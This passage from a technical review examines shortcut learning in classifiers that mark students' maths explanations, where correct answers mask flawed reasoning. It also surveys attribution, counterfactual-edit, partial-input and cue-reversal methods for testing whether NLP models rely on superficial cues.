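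The first two questions account for 71 per cent of the flawed-reasoning cases because common faulty methods happen to give the right answer for the numbers chosen. For example, a student who subtracts 5 from 8 and adds a minus sign gets −3, which is correct. But misunderstanding the equation 2*y* = 24 doesn't lead anyone to 12 by accident, and only 0.06 per cent of the responses to that question are flawed-reasoning cases.

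Teachers and researchers knew of this problem long before anyone trained a classifier on student work. In 1978, Brown and Burton described faulty arithmetic procedures that give correct outputs for some inputs. The mathematics teacher Craig Barton made it a rule of question design that a student who holds the misconception should not be able to answer correctly. Imran and Bulathwela call a violation of this rule a coincidental correctness path. A question writer can look for one by applying each known error to the chosen numbers, and change the numbers if the result is correct. Here, asking for (−5) − (−8) would have avoided the problem.

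They also checked whether the problem was specific to one type of question. One of them classed six of the 15 questions as procedural (answerable with a memorised rule), eight as conceptual and one as mixed. The odds of a flawed-reasoning case were 5.6 times as high on procedural questions as on conceptual ones, but the odds ratio fell to 1.0 without the top two questions, so the vulnerability lies in those two questions rather than in procedural questions in general.

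The student's rule for negative numbers is clearly flawed because it fails on other numbers. The label is less clear for the other question, A/10 = 9/15. One method that Imran and Bulathwela describe is mechanical cross-multiplication, which gives 15A = 90 and A = 6. This works for every such equation, even if the student does not know why. Whether such a response should be labelled "flawed" depends on whether the marker is judging the method or the student's understanding.

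### What the models caught and missed

Imran and Bulathwela fine-tuned two small models on the training responses: BERT and T5-small, which takes text as input and generates its verdict as text. They also gave written instructions for the task, without further training, to three larger models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two open models of different sizes from Meta's Llama family. The table gives the recall for each group.

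| Model | Sound reasoning | Wrong answer | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, fine-tuned | 94.9% | 98.1% | 57% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 99.6% | 100% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 94.0% | 90.6% | 84% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 68.3% | 88.5% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 55.3% | 74.0% | 84% |

The first two columns come from a sample of 500 responses with the natural mix of classes. That sample contains only about eight flawed-reasoning cases, so the last column uses all 61. The 95 per cent confidence intervals in that column extend about 12 points either way, from 45 to 69 per cent for T5 and from 72 to 91 per cent for Gemini. The difference between those two models is statistically significant (*p* = 0.005), but the differences among the prompted models are not worth interpreting.

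BERT and T5 separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Nearly all their difficulty is in telling sound from flawed reasoning when the answer is correct. The prompted models identify more of the flawed cases, but a model can raise its recall on those cases by labelling more responses as flawed. The smaller Llama model identifies as many as Gemini does, but it also fails to recognise almost half of the sound responses. When Imran and Bulathwela let Gemini reason for longer, its balanced accuracy (the average recall across the three groups) fell from 87.6 to 86.2 per cent.

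The comparison between fine-tuned and prompted models isn't like for like either. The instructions included explicit guidance about correct answers with flawed reasoning, whereas BERT and T5 had to learn from at most 282 examples that such cases matter. Imran and Bulathwela's instructions also beat a published alternative, by 84 to 59 per cent, on the same 61 test cases, but this comparison also doesn't count false alarms.

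### Eight false alarms for each detection

The Imran and Bulathwela companion paper replaces the three classes with a rubric based on the distinction between answer marks and method marks. A prompted model assigns each response one of four labels: clear reasoning, reasoning that needs clarification, a misconception, or a wrong answer. The prompt includes a mark scheme that describes the expected method. With this rubric, Gemma 4, an open Google model that can run on consumer hardware, detected 83.6 per cent of the flawed-reasoning cases and wrongly reported a misconception in 18.0 per cent of the sound responses.

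Those rates may look acceptable, but sound responses are 36 times as common as flawed ones. The number of false alarms per detection is

$$\frac{\text{sound responses} \times \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{flawed responses} \times \text{recall}} = \frac{2221 \times 0.180}{61 \times 0.836} \approx \frac{400}{51} \approx 7.8$$

A teacher who followed up every report would find a real misconception about once in nine times. Wrong answers don't enter the calculation because the answer key identifies them. The same calculation for the other two models in the companion paper gives a very different picture of BERT:

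| Model | Flawed cases caught, of 61 | Sound responses wrongly reported, of 2,221 | False alarms per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 35 | about 16 | under 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 43 | about 198 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 4, prompted | 51 | about 400 | 7.8 |

Imran and Bulathwela conclude that unaided classification is unworkable at any foreseeable accuracy when cases are rare. Their own BERT is a counterexample for false alarms, since most of its reports are right, but it misses 26 cases.

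The first paper's figure of 4.3 false alarms per detection for Gemini isn't comparable with the 7.8 for Gemma, because it comes from applying Gemini's 6 per cent error rate on sound responses to all the other responses, including the wrong answers. If only sound responses count, as in the formula above, Gemini's figure falls to 2.6.

The mark scheme reduced false alarms but did not improve detection. Without it, Gemma caught the same share of flawed cases but wrongly reported 25.4 per cent of the sound responses, which raises the number of false alarms per detection to about 11. Gemma also asked for clarification on seven of the 61 flawed cases (11.5 per cent). The annotators had coded most of these seven as "Irrelevant" because they couldn't identify a specific misconception either. So at least four of the 61 cases may have no flaw visible to any classifier.

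Imran and Bulathwela propose sending doubtful cases back to the student with a follow-up question, such as a similar problem on which the suspected rule would fail. They generated such questions for seven of the flawed cases but have not yet given them to students.

### The same gap in solutions written by a model

Imran and Bulathwela tested whether the problem extends beyond these 15 questions by running Gemini 3 Flash on PRM800K, a collection of competition mathematics solutions written by a language model, in which people have marked the faulty steps. They took 200 solutions with a reasoning error and a correct final answer, and 200 matched solutions with a wrong final answer. Gemini detected the error in 83 per cent of the first group and 93.5 per cent of the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.003).

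Gemini wasn't fine-tuned on the student data, so the rarity of flawed cases in that data can't explain this gap. A prompted model also seems to miss more errors when the final answer is correct, though the effect is smaller than in BERT. But a shortcut isn't the only possible cause. A wrong final answer proves that there is an error somewhere, which gives even an ideal marker more evidence. The errors may also differ, because one that leaves the final answer intact may be smaller or may be corrected a few lines later.

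### Training remedies that made no clear difference

Imran and Bulathwela's companion paper lists five attempts to improve BERT's recall. They sampled the rare class more often, added artificially varied examples, and used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right with confidence. They also tried a cross-encoder, which reads two texts together, and rephrased the task as natural language inference. All five results fell within the original BERT's confidence interval.

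That interval runs from 44.5 to 69.4 per cent, or 28 to 42 of the 61 cases, so a remedy that corrected seven of the 26 missed cases would have counted as no improvement. A paired test would have been more sensitive, since every version was tested on the same 61 cases. Imran and Bulathwela used McNemar's test, which counts only the cases on which two classifiers disagree, to compare T5 with Gemini. They don't report it for the remedies or give the five results separately. The experiments rule out a dramatic gain, but a remedy may still have produced a smaller, useful one.

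If the remedies did fail, the likely reason is a shortage of different examples of flawed reasoning. Resampling and focal loss give the rare cases more weight but don't add new ones. Outside the two common questions, there are 98 flawed-reasoning cases spread over 13 questions. About 80 of these would be available for training, which is very few for learning to recognize flawed reasoning.

Larger models may rely less on shortcuts. On the full competition data, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters, about 36 times the size of BERT, and it chose the right label for 89.9 per cent of responses. GPT-5, prompted but not fine-tuned, did so for 72.3 per cent, so fine-tuning does better than prompting on the task as a whole. But flawed-reasoning cases make up only about 1 per cent of the data, and overall accuracy would hardly change if the larger model missed every one of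 them. The high scores of the winning competition entries have the same limitation because they also average over all the labels.

### The two span ratios

Imran and Bulathwela used integrated gradients to find out why their classifier missed so many cases of flawed reasoning. The answer tokens received 1.19 times as much attribution as the explanation tokens in the cases it missed, but only 0.68 times as much in the cases it caught. They conclude that the classifier has learned to treat a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning.

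The first paper calls this analysis "exploratory" and says that it "suggests" a shortcut. The companion paper says that integrated gradients "confirms the mechanism", but nothing in it justifies the stronger wording. It reports no new ratios and cites only Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 general review of shortcut learning for the claim.

Neither paper states the settings behind the ratios. The first compares T5 with BERT and then refers only to "the model", so the ratios could belong to either. Both papers also omit the baseline, the class whose score was explained and the treatment of spans of different lengths, each of which can change whether a span ratio is above or below 1. The first paper refers readers to a code repository for its replication scripts, which may record these settings. The method itself is also in doubt, because integrated gradients often failed to pick out planted tokens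 in BERT.

These doubts affect the comparison between the two groups less than they affect either ratio alone. If Imran and Bulathwela used the same settings throughout, a setting that inflates the answer's share should inflate it in both groups, and the difference between 1.19 and 0.68 would still need an explanation.

### Other explanations for the difference

Chance is one possible explanation, because the groups are small (26 missed cases and 35 caught ones, for T5 and for the companion paper's BERT) and the ratios have no confidence intervals. With ratios averaged as logarithms, groups of this size can distinguish 1.19 from 0.68 if the ratios for individual responses typically lie within a factor of three of their group's average. If they vary more widely, the difference could be noise.

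The length of the explanations could also account for the higher ratio, if the ratios compare sums over spans. A fall from 16 words to 9 would then be enough to raise the ratio from 0.68 to 1.19. Missed cases may well have shorter explanations, since a flaw is harder to see in a few words. The classifier would then miss these cases because they contain little evidence, and their short explanations would also raise the ratio, even without a shortcut.

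The difference could also come from the questions. About 44 of the 61 test cases should belong to the two common questions, if the test set has the same mix as the full data. The classifier had far more flawed examples of these to learn from, so it probably catches more of them. The questions also differ in the form of their answers and in what students write about them, so their ratios may differ too. In the following invented example, the ratio depends only on the question and has nothing to do with whether the classifier caught the flaw:

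| | Cases caught | Cases missed | Span ratio of every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two common questions | 33 | 11 | 0.62 |
| Other 13 questions | 2 | 15 | 1.60 |
| Average ratio | 0.68 | 1.19 | |

The averages match the published figures exactly. Real data would not match so closely, but the example shows that the published ratios can't separate an effect of the question from an effect of the shortcut. Comparing missed and caught cases within a single question would separate them. The question about (−8) − (−5) should have about 25 cases in the test set, a small sample but still worth comparing.

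Another difficulty is that the two groups received different verdicts. Every flawed-reasoning case has a correct answer, so when the classifier called one flawed, something in the explanation must have led it to do so. One would expect the explanation to receive more attribution in those cases, whatever the classifier does elsewhere. The missed cases all received the verdict "sound", so it is natural to compare them with the 2,221 responses whose reasoning really was sound, nearly all of which BERT classified correctly. If the ratio for those is also about 1.19, that ratio is typical of "sound" verdicts and doesn't explain why the classifier made a mistake. Imran and Bulathwela don't report the ratio for those responses.

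### How much the classifier uses the explanations

A classifier that only checked answers would treat all correct answers to a question alike, but BERT reported a flaw in about 51 of the 2,282 correct answers, and 35 of those reports were right. Picking 51 correct answers at random would have found one or two flawed ones. Knowing which questions are risky would not have been enough either. If the question about (−8) − (−5) had an average number of correct answers, about one in six of them was flawed, so 51 random picks from that question would have found about eight. BERT must have used the explanations to find 35.

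The classifier may still not have judged the reasoning. The Learning Agency notes that the competition's training and test sets used the same 15 questions, and students who make the same mistake often describe it in similar words. A classifier could learn that "8 minus 5 is 3" followed by "negatives" tends to go with the label "flawed" without representing the rule behind those words. It would then catch the mistake only in familiar wordings. A span ratio can't detect this shortcut because it would lie inside the explanation span.

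The classifier's preference for "sound" also doesn't necessarily mean that it ignores the explanations. Sound reasoning is 36 times as common as flawed reasoning among correct answers. A marker who reads every explanation carefully and wants to make as few errors as possible should therefore report a flaw only when a student with flawed reasoning is more than 36 times as likely to write those words as a student with sound reasoning. Few short explanations provide such strong evidence. On the question about (−8) − (−5), the same marker would need a factor of only about five, and so would catch more of the flaws. BERT's weighted loss should have lowered these thresholds, but Imran and Bulathwela don't give the weights.

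### The case for an answer shortcut

The best evidence for the shortcut is that BERT's errors are concentrated in the flawed-reasoning cases, where an answer shortcut should fail. These made up 61 of the 3,702 test responses but accounted for 26 of BERT's roughly 42 errors. The loss calculation predicted this pattern, and T5, which has a different architecture, also had by far its lowest recall on flawed-reasoning cases.

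Most of the explanations that BERT missed contained evidence of a flaw that another model could use, so illegible or mislabelled responses can't account for most of the misses. Gemma caught 51 of the 61 cases, so even if these include all 35 that BERT caught, Gemma caught at least 16 of the 26 that BERT missed. If Gemma had reported flaws indiscriminately, at the 18 per cent rate it showed on sound responses, it would have caught about five of those 26.

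The span ratios differ in the direction that the shortcut hypothesis predicts. More attribution to the explanation in the missed cases would have suggested that the classifier relied on the explanation but misread it. The strongest interpretation is that BERT classifies the reasoning as sound when the answer is correct, unless it detects a flaw it recognises in the explanation. This would fit both the 57 per cent recall and the ratios.

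This account is reasonable, and more likely than not it describes the classifier's general behaviour. The errors support it more than the ratios do. It is unclear whether BERT gave too little weight to the 26 explanations or couldn't interpret them.

BERT's own probabilities would give a first indication. One could lower the threshold for reporting a flaw until BERT, like Gemma, wrongly reported 18 per cent of the sound responses. If the 26 missed explanations had no influence on its output, BERT would catch only four or five of them at the new threshold. If it caught 15 or 20, the flaws had been affecting its output all along, but too weakly to change the verdict. Imran and Bulathwela report results at only one threshold. A more direct test would be to keep the student's −3, replace her explanation with a sound one, and see whether BERT's output changes.

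## Tests that remove or edit part of the input

An attribution estimates how much the student's −3 contributed to a verdict without changing the response, while an edit changes the response. If a researcher replaces only the student's explanation with a sound one and the output changes, the new explanation caused the change. This result doesn't depend on a baseline or on a choice between sums and means. But it shows only the effect of one replacement on one response's verdict, and a different replacement might have had a different effect.

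### Four versions of one response

The researcher can vary the answer and the explanation separately and run the classifier on all four combinations. The sound explanation is "Taking away −5 is the same as adding 5, so I went up 5 from −8", and the flawed one is "I took the smaller number from the bigger one and kept the minus sign". Both leave out the ending of the student's own explanation, "the answer is −3", because it would contradict a changed answer and give the classifier access to the old one.

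| Answer | Explanation | Answer-checker | Explanation-reader | Careful marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Sound | Sound | Sound | Sound |
| −3 | Flawed | Sound | Flawed | Flawed |
| 3 | Sound | Wrong answer | Sound | Wrong answer |
| 3 | Flawed | Wrong answer | Flawed | Wrong answer |

The careful marker follows the intended rule. The answer-checker considers only whether the answer is right and departs from the rule only in the flawed-reasoning row. The explanation-reader considers only the explanation and departs from the rule in both rows with wrong answers.

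Many classifiers will be mixtures that give some weight to each span, and verdicts alone can't identify them. The researcher also needs the scores. Let *f*(*a*, *e*) be the log-odds that the classifier gives to "sound", where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *e* is 1 for a sound explanation and 0 for a flawed one. Two quantities are useful:

$$\text{explanation effect} = f(1,1) - f(1,0)$$

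$$\text{interaction} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

With invented scores, the four kinds of classifier look like this:

| Classifier | −3, sound | −3, flawed | 3, sound | 3, flawed | Explanation effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-checker | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation-reader | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 6 | 0 |
| Mixture | 5 | 1 | −3 | −7 | 4 | 0 |
| Careful marker | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 8 | 8 |

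A positive score means the verdict is "sound", so the mixture accepts and rejects the same responses as the answer-checker. But the flaw lowers the mixture's score by 4, which is almost enough to change the verdict. A stricter threshold would correct the mixture's mistake, but no threshold would correct the answer-checker's. The careful marker has a large interaction because a sound explanation raises its score only when the answer is also right.

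An explanation effect near zero could mean that the classifier ignores explanations, or that it uses them but doesn't detect this particular flaw. The researcher can distinguish the two by trying a more obvious flaw, such as "I guessed". If the score then drops, the classifier does use explanations but missed the subtler flaw. This test could help explain why BERT missed 26 of the flawed-reasoning cases in the Eedi data. A useful control is to reword the explanation but keep the flaw. If this changes the score as much as substituting a sound explanation does, the classifier is responding to the wording rather than the reasoning.

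### What a model can do with part of the input

In a partial-input test, the researcher hides part of the input and checks how well a model can still predict the label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers on ten inference datasets using only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis. On several of them, the classifiers did significantly better than always choosing the most common label. One reason was that hypotheses that contradicted the first sentence, the premise, often contained "no", "sleeping" or "cat".

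Large language models can do something similar without any training on the task. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests but not the questions. Each prompt also included 5 to 25 solved examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was significantly higher than always picking the most common letter would give. Llama 2 had the largest gain, 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it got 58.5 per cent right.

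They then looked for the cause. To test for memorisation, they wrote prompts that only a model that had seen the test could answer, for example with the correct choice printed four times under different letters. Accuracy stayed close to the level of guessing. They also had the models judge each choice separately. On two of the three tests, this was less accurate than showing the four choices together, so the models were probably comparing the choices. In HellaSwag, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, which may have left a difference in style.

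A model might also infer the missing question from the choices. Balepur and colleagues tested this by asking the models to guess the question and then answer their own guess. This was about as accurate as answering from the choices directly. They examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 had answered correctly this way and had written a question that one of the choices could answer. In 42 per cent of these cases, its question meant the same as the original.

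*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool based on this distinction. In one example, the choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can from the shallow cue that it is the only drink. It could also reason that the other three are hard to dispose of, guess that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for the right reason. The tool has three models answer from the choices alone and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut if they choose correctly but the guessed question doesn't match the real one.

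GPT-5 judged whether the guessed questions matched the originals, and it agreed with human annotators 82 per cent of the time. Labelling every item free of shortcuts would have agreed with them 64 per cent of the time. The tool flagged 21 per cent of the questions in one of the 12 benchmarks it was run on. But the models guess the question after choosing an answer, so a match shows only that they could have used the question to choose it, and they may still have used the shallow cue.

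The distinction also applies to a marking classifier that sees only the explanation. With only 15 questions, "8 minus 5 is 3, and since there are negatives" is enough to identify the question, which determines the correct answer. High accuracy would therefore not prove that the classifier relied on superficial wording.

### A cue in the data and a shortcut in the model

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) argue in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* that a strong partial-input result does not show that a model trained on the full input takes the same shortcut. In their thought experiment, a person who learns a task from examples with the relevant context removed must rely on whatever clues remain, but the same person might learn the task properly from complete examples.

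They tested this with RoBERTa on SNLI, a large inference dataset. A model trained on the hypotheses alone was right 70 per cent of the time, and one trained on both sentences was right 91 per cent. They then picked examples that a simple model had classified correctly, either from the hypothesis alone or by treating the text as an unordered collection of words and short phrases, so the cues in these examples pointed to the right label. They rewrote each premise by hand to make a different label correct and left the hypothesis unchanged. For instance, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted the original premise, which was set in a green field. In the edited premise, an ox carries the girl through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows.

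A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep its old label and be wrong. The full-input RoBERTa gave the new label on about 73 per cent of the 300 edited SNLI examples and 75 per cent of another 300 from a related task, compared with only 16 and 24 per cent for a simple model based on words and short phrases. So RoBERTa used the premise, despite the strong cues in its training data. Its accuracy was still well below its usual 91 per cent, and was only 42 per cent when the correct label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". Some of the remaining errors probably come from the cues, although the rewritten examples may also be harder.

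Hand-written edits are slow to produce. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test by replacing one part of an input with the same part of another example chosen at random. A premise about a barking dog has nothing to do with a hypothesis about men shuffling around, so the right label becomes "neutral". They considered only the set *S* of examples that the model *M* had not already called neutral. For an example with parts $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a replacement $x_1'$, the attentiveness of the model is essentially

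$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x_1,x_2)\in S} \mathbf{1}\big[M(x_1', x_2) \neq M(x_1, x_2)\big]$$

which is the share of its predictions that change. They drew five replacements per example and checked a sample by hand. On each of their ten datasets, the old label was wrong for the new combination in at least 92 per cent of the sample.

The study found that reliance on partial input depended mainly on the dataset, and that models did not always use the cues that a partial-input test had found. GPT-3 ignored part of the input more often when its prompt contained more solved examples, but its accuracy on the ordinary test rose, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

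The equivalent test for a marking classifier keeps the question and the −3 but swaps in an explanation that a student wrote for a different question. If the verdict stays "sound", it depends very little on the explanation. If the verdict changes, the classifier may have responded only to the mention of fractions, so we still need the four versions to find out whether it distinguishes sound from flawed reasoning on the same topic.

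Low accuracy on partial input can also mislead, because some simple patterns appear only when a model sees both parts of the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example from SNLI, where several premises ending in the word "camera" are paired with a hypothesis about a crying child and labeled "contradiction". The paper also reports that a model given the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise correctly classified examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, even though one extra noun is hardly enough to judge an inference. The answer shortcut also needs both parts. On a mixed set of questions, a model that sees only the answer could do badly while one that also sees the question learns which answer goes with each question.

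### Explanations that give away the label

Showing a model only the explanation is an unreliable way to measure how much the reasoning contributes, because the explanation may state or hint at the label. Researchers call this label leakage. The −3 at the end of the student's explanation is an example.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained versions of T5 on human-written explanations for the correct labels, with and without the original input. The explanations came from E-SNLI, which adds them to SNLI, and from the two versions of CoS-E, which add them to multiple-choice questions about everyday life.

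| Dataset | Explanation only | Explanation and input |
|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CoS-E, version 1.0 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| CoS-E, version 1.11 | 68.6% | 80.8% |

On E-SNLI, the model's accuracy depended little on the two sentences whose relation it was supposed to judge. Part of this is legitimate, because annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, and a good explanation gives real evidence for its label. But the instructions also varied with the label, so an explanation's form could reveal the label regardless of its content, and accuracy doesn't show how much form and content each contributed.

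RORA is a method for separating them. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, wanted to score how much an explanation adds beyond restating the answer. They used integrated gradients for the first of three steps:

1. They train a small model, FastText, to predict the label from the explanation alone. Because it is too simple to follow an argument, it has to rely on giveaway words. They compute its IG attributions, average them for each word over the whole dataset, and flag the words above a threshold.
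2. They mask the flagged words and have a T5 model fill the gaps once for each possible label. "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False", while the rest of the explanation and the correct label stay the same.
3. They train a larger model, the evaluator, on all these versions together, with a penalty that discourages it from using anything that works in one version but not in another.

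The penalty comes from a method called invariant risk minimisation. If *e* indexes the versions of the dataset, $L^e$ is the loss on version *e*, and Φ is the evaluator, training minimises

$$\sum_e \Big( L^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, L^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

Here *w* is a multiplier on the evaluator's output. If making the output slightly more or less confident would reduce the loss on one version, the gradient is not zero, which adds a penalty to the training loss. An evaluator that relies on "The answer is True" would be too confident on the version where that sentence is false, so ignoring the sentence reduces the penalty. λ controls the strength of the penalty.

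The final score for an explanation *r* of a label *y* on a question *x* is an average over the test set:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where Θ is a second model that never sees explanations. The score measures how much more probable the right label becomes once the evaluator has the explanation. Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer. The comparison column uses an evaluator trained without any of the three steps.

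| Explanation | RORA | Without the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts written by people | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| The same facts plus a sentence stating the label | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| The question and answer combined into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| Only the sentence stating the label | 0.038 | 0.673 |

Random guessing on a true-or-false question gives a loss of 0.693, so reading the label removed nearly all of the ordinary evaluator's uncertainty, and the facts did not reduce it further. With RORA, adding the sentence that states the label barely changed the score of the facts, and that sentence scored low by itself. RORA's scores for individual explanations correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for an earlier method. This is a clear improvement, but it leaves most of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

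IG is easier to trust here than in a fine-tuned BERT because FastText averages word vectors and passes the result through a linear layer, and the common attribution methods largely agree on linear models. But the comparison removes all three steps at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from IG. The results also depend on the settings. A looser threshold left some credit for restating the question and answer, and a value of λ above 100 pushed all the scores towards zero.

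RORA would need another component to mark students' explanations, because it measures whether an explanation is informative, not whether it is true. A student who writes "I kept the minus sign because both numbers are negative" has given an informative account of a bad method. RORA's first two steps could still be used to find the places in an explanation that give away the answer and produce versions with different numbers there.

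### Attributions that tell researchers what to edit

Some researchers use attributions to choose their edits. This also tests the attributions, because changing a word with a high integrated gradients (IG) score should affect the output more than changing a word with a low score.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied IG to a model that answers questions about pictures. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the model correctly answered "very", but "symmetrical" had a low attribution. When they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical", the model still answered "very". Across the dataset, replacing the subject of the question with an unrelated noun of low attribution, such as "childhood", left 75.6 per cent of the correct answers unchanged.

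They also put phrases that shouldn't change the answer, such as "in not a lot of words", at the start of each question. They chose phrases made of words that IG scored highly, and as a control used phrases such as "answer this", whose words had low scores. They repeated the experiment with a model that answers questions about tables. In the results below, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly with every phrase in the group.

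| Model | Original accuracy | With high-attribution phrases | With low-attribution phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about pictures | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Questions about tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

The control makes this good evidence for the attributions. Any unfamiliar opening seems to hurt the picture model, but it lost 42 points with the phrases that IG had picked out and only 14 with the harmless-looking control phrases. The comparison for tables is less even because it uses four high-attribution phrases and only two controls. Still, when each phrase was added on its own to the start of the question, the high-attribution phrases lowered accuracy to between 16 and 24 per cent, and the controls only to 31 or 32 per cent.

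IG also helped to predict when another kind of edit would fool a model. Earlier researchers had fooled reading-comprehension models by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 such attempts. When the added sentence left out a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, 63 per cent of attempts failed, compared with 40 per cent of the other attempts.

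These results look more favourable to IG than the tests with planted tokens in BERT, but the picture model processes questions with an LSTM, and Bastings and colleagues found that IG worked much better on an LSTM than on BERT. These tests were also easier to pass, because IG only had to find words that mattered more than others, not the one or two that determined the label.

*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* is closer to marking. Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020) applied IG to two neural networks that score school essays, SkipFlow and a memory network. They removed words in order of attribution, lowest first. On average, SkipFlow needed 31 per cent of the words to give a score within one point of the original, and the memory network needed 51 per cent. These averages are hard to interpret because the eight essay tasks have different scales, and a one-point error is much larger on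 a scale of 0 to 3 than on a scale of 0 to 60.

A comparison with random deletion is more informative. Removing the 20 per cent of words with the lowest attributions changed the memory network's scores by less than 1 per cent, whereas in earlier research, removing about as many words at random lowered them by 20 per cent. So the attributions identified words that the network did not need.

The most damaging edits did not require attributions. Parekh and colleagues shuffled all the words in an essay, which destroys any argument, and the scores changed by about 7 per cent for SkipFlow and 1 per cent for the memory network. They also inserted false statements, such as the claim that the world is flat. When the statement came first, about 70 per cent of its words ranked among the top fifth by attribution, and in one example SkipFlow's score rose from 24 to 25 out of 30. Both networks' scores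 depended mainly on which words an essay contained and little on their combined meaning, which a span ratio would not have revealed.

### From single words to rules

Editing one response shows something the model depends on in that response. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, tried to find rules that a model follows across many texts and to measure how much harm they do. Using RoBERTa models trained for inference and for sentiment, they masked a text's tokens one by one, starting with the lowest IG score, until the predicted label changed, and then restored the last one. The tokens still visible and the predicted label form a candidate rule, such as "don't like" → negative.

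They then looked for texts containing those tokens in a second dataset from a different source. A rule counted as a shortcut if it met three conditions:

- the model gave the rule's label to more than 50 per cent of those texts
- on the original data, more than 70 per cent of the model's predictions that fitted the rule were correct
- on the second dataset, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was more than 5 points lower on texts with the tokens than overall

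| Tokens | Label | Share given the label, second dataset | Correct, original data | Change in F1, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" in the second sentence | Contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "never" in the second sentence | Contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| "soon" in the second sentence | Neutral | 64.1% | 100% | −6.5 |
| "worst" | Negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |

The method recovered two known shortcuts, the words "not" and "never" as cues for "contradiction", and found a new rule for "soon". "Worst" is a legitimate sign of a negative review, but many of the Amazon reviews in the second dataset mixed praise with complaints, and the model apparently based its predictions on only one of the two.

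The severity figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because masking edits the input but the later steps only observe how the model performs on texts that happen to contain a word. Sentences with "not" may be harder for other reasons, and the 55.6-point drop would include that difficulty. Removing or replacing "not" in those same sentences would show how much of the drop the word causes. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't validate the rules they found, and that the method can't detect abstract cues such as the overlap between two sentences.

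### Reversing a cue

If a cue goes with one label in training and the other in testing, a model that relies on it will do worse than chance, which difficulty alone would not cause. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used this design to test misinformation detectors. They had a language model rewrite true and false texts so that, for example, most false texts in the training data used simple words and most true ones used complex words, then reversed the pairing in the test data. In a human check, the rewriting preserved whether a text was true or false in 91 per cent of cases. The table gives average accuracy over 16 datasets.

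| Detector | Original texts | Sentiment reversed | Word choice reversed | Author's apparent age reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.1% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 73.4% |
| DeBERTa | 80.2% | 19.2% | 6.4% | 74.6% |
| Mistral, prompted | 53.9% | 51.9% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3, prompted | 58.8% | 52.6% | 56.9% | 53.8% |

An accuracy of 7 per cent is strong evidence that BERT had learned to classify by word choice. After training on texts with the sentiment cue, DeBERTa also classified sentiment better in two unrelated datasets, without training on that task. The author's apparent age had little effect, probably because the rewriting failed. Human judges could hardly tell which age the language model had been asked to imitate.

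The prompted models that Wan and colleagues conclude are robust to shortcuts never trained on the altered texts, so they had no opportunity to learn the cue. Their accuracy was also not far above 50 per cent to begin with. The comparison shows the effect of training on biased data, not that larger models are immune to it. The BERT and DeBERTa detectors weren't fully fine-tuned. Wan and colleagues kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only a small network on top, which may have made it harder for the detectors to learn anything subtler than style.

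### The objection that edited texts are unnatural

A classifier may behave oddly on an edited text because it has never seen a text like it. Suppose a researcher deletes the student's explanation and the verdict changes from "sound" to "flawed". The classifier may have been using the explanation, or it may be reacting to the blank, since every training example had text there. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues reject deletion as a test of attentiveness.

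Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, measured how much unnatural input can distort a result. They fine-tuned BERT on three reading tasks and then showed it only the words that people had marked as relevant. Replacing the other words with mask tokens gave lower accuracy than deleting them on all three tasks, although both edits leave the same information. But on one task, deleting everything except the relevant sentences raised accuracy from 68 to 74 per cent. The distortion depends on the kind of edit and the task.

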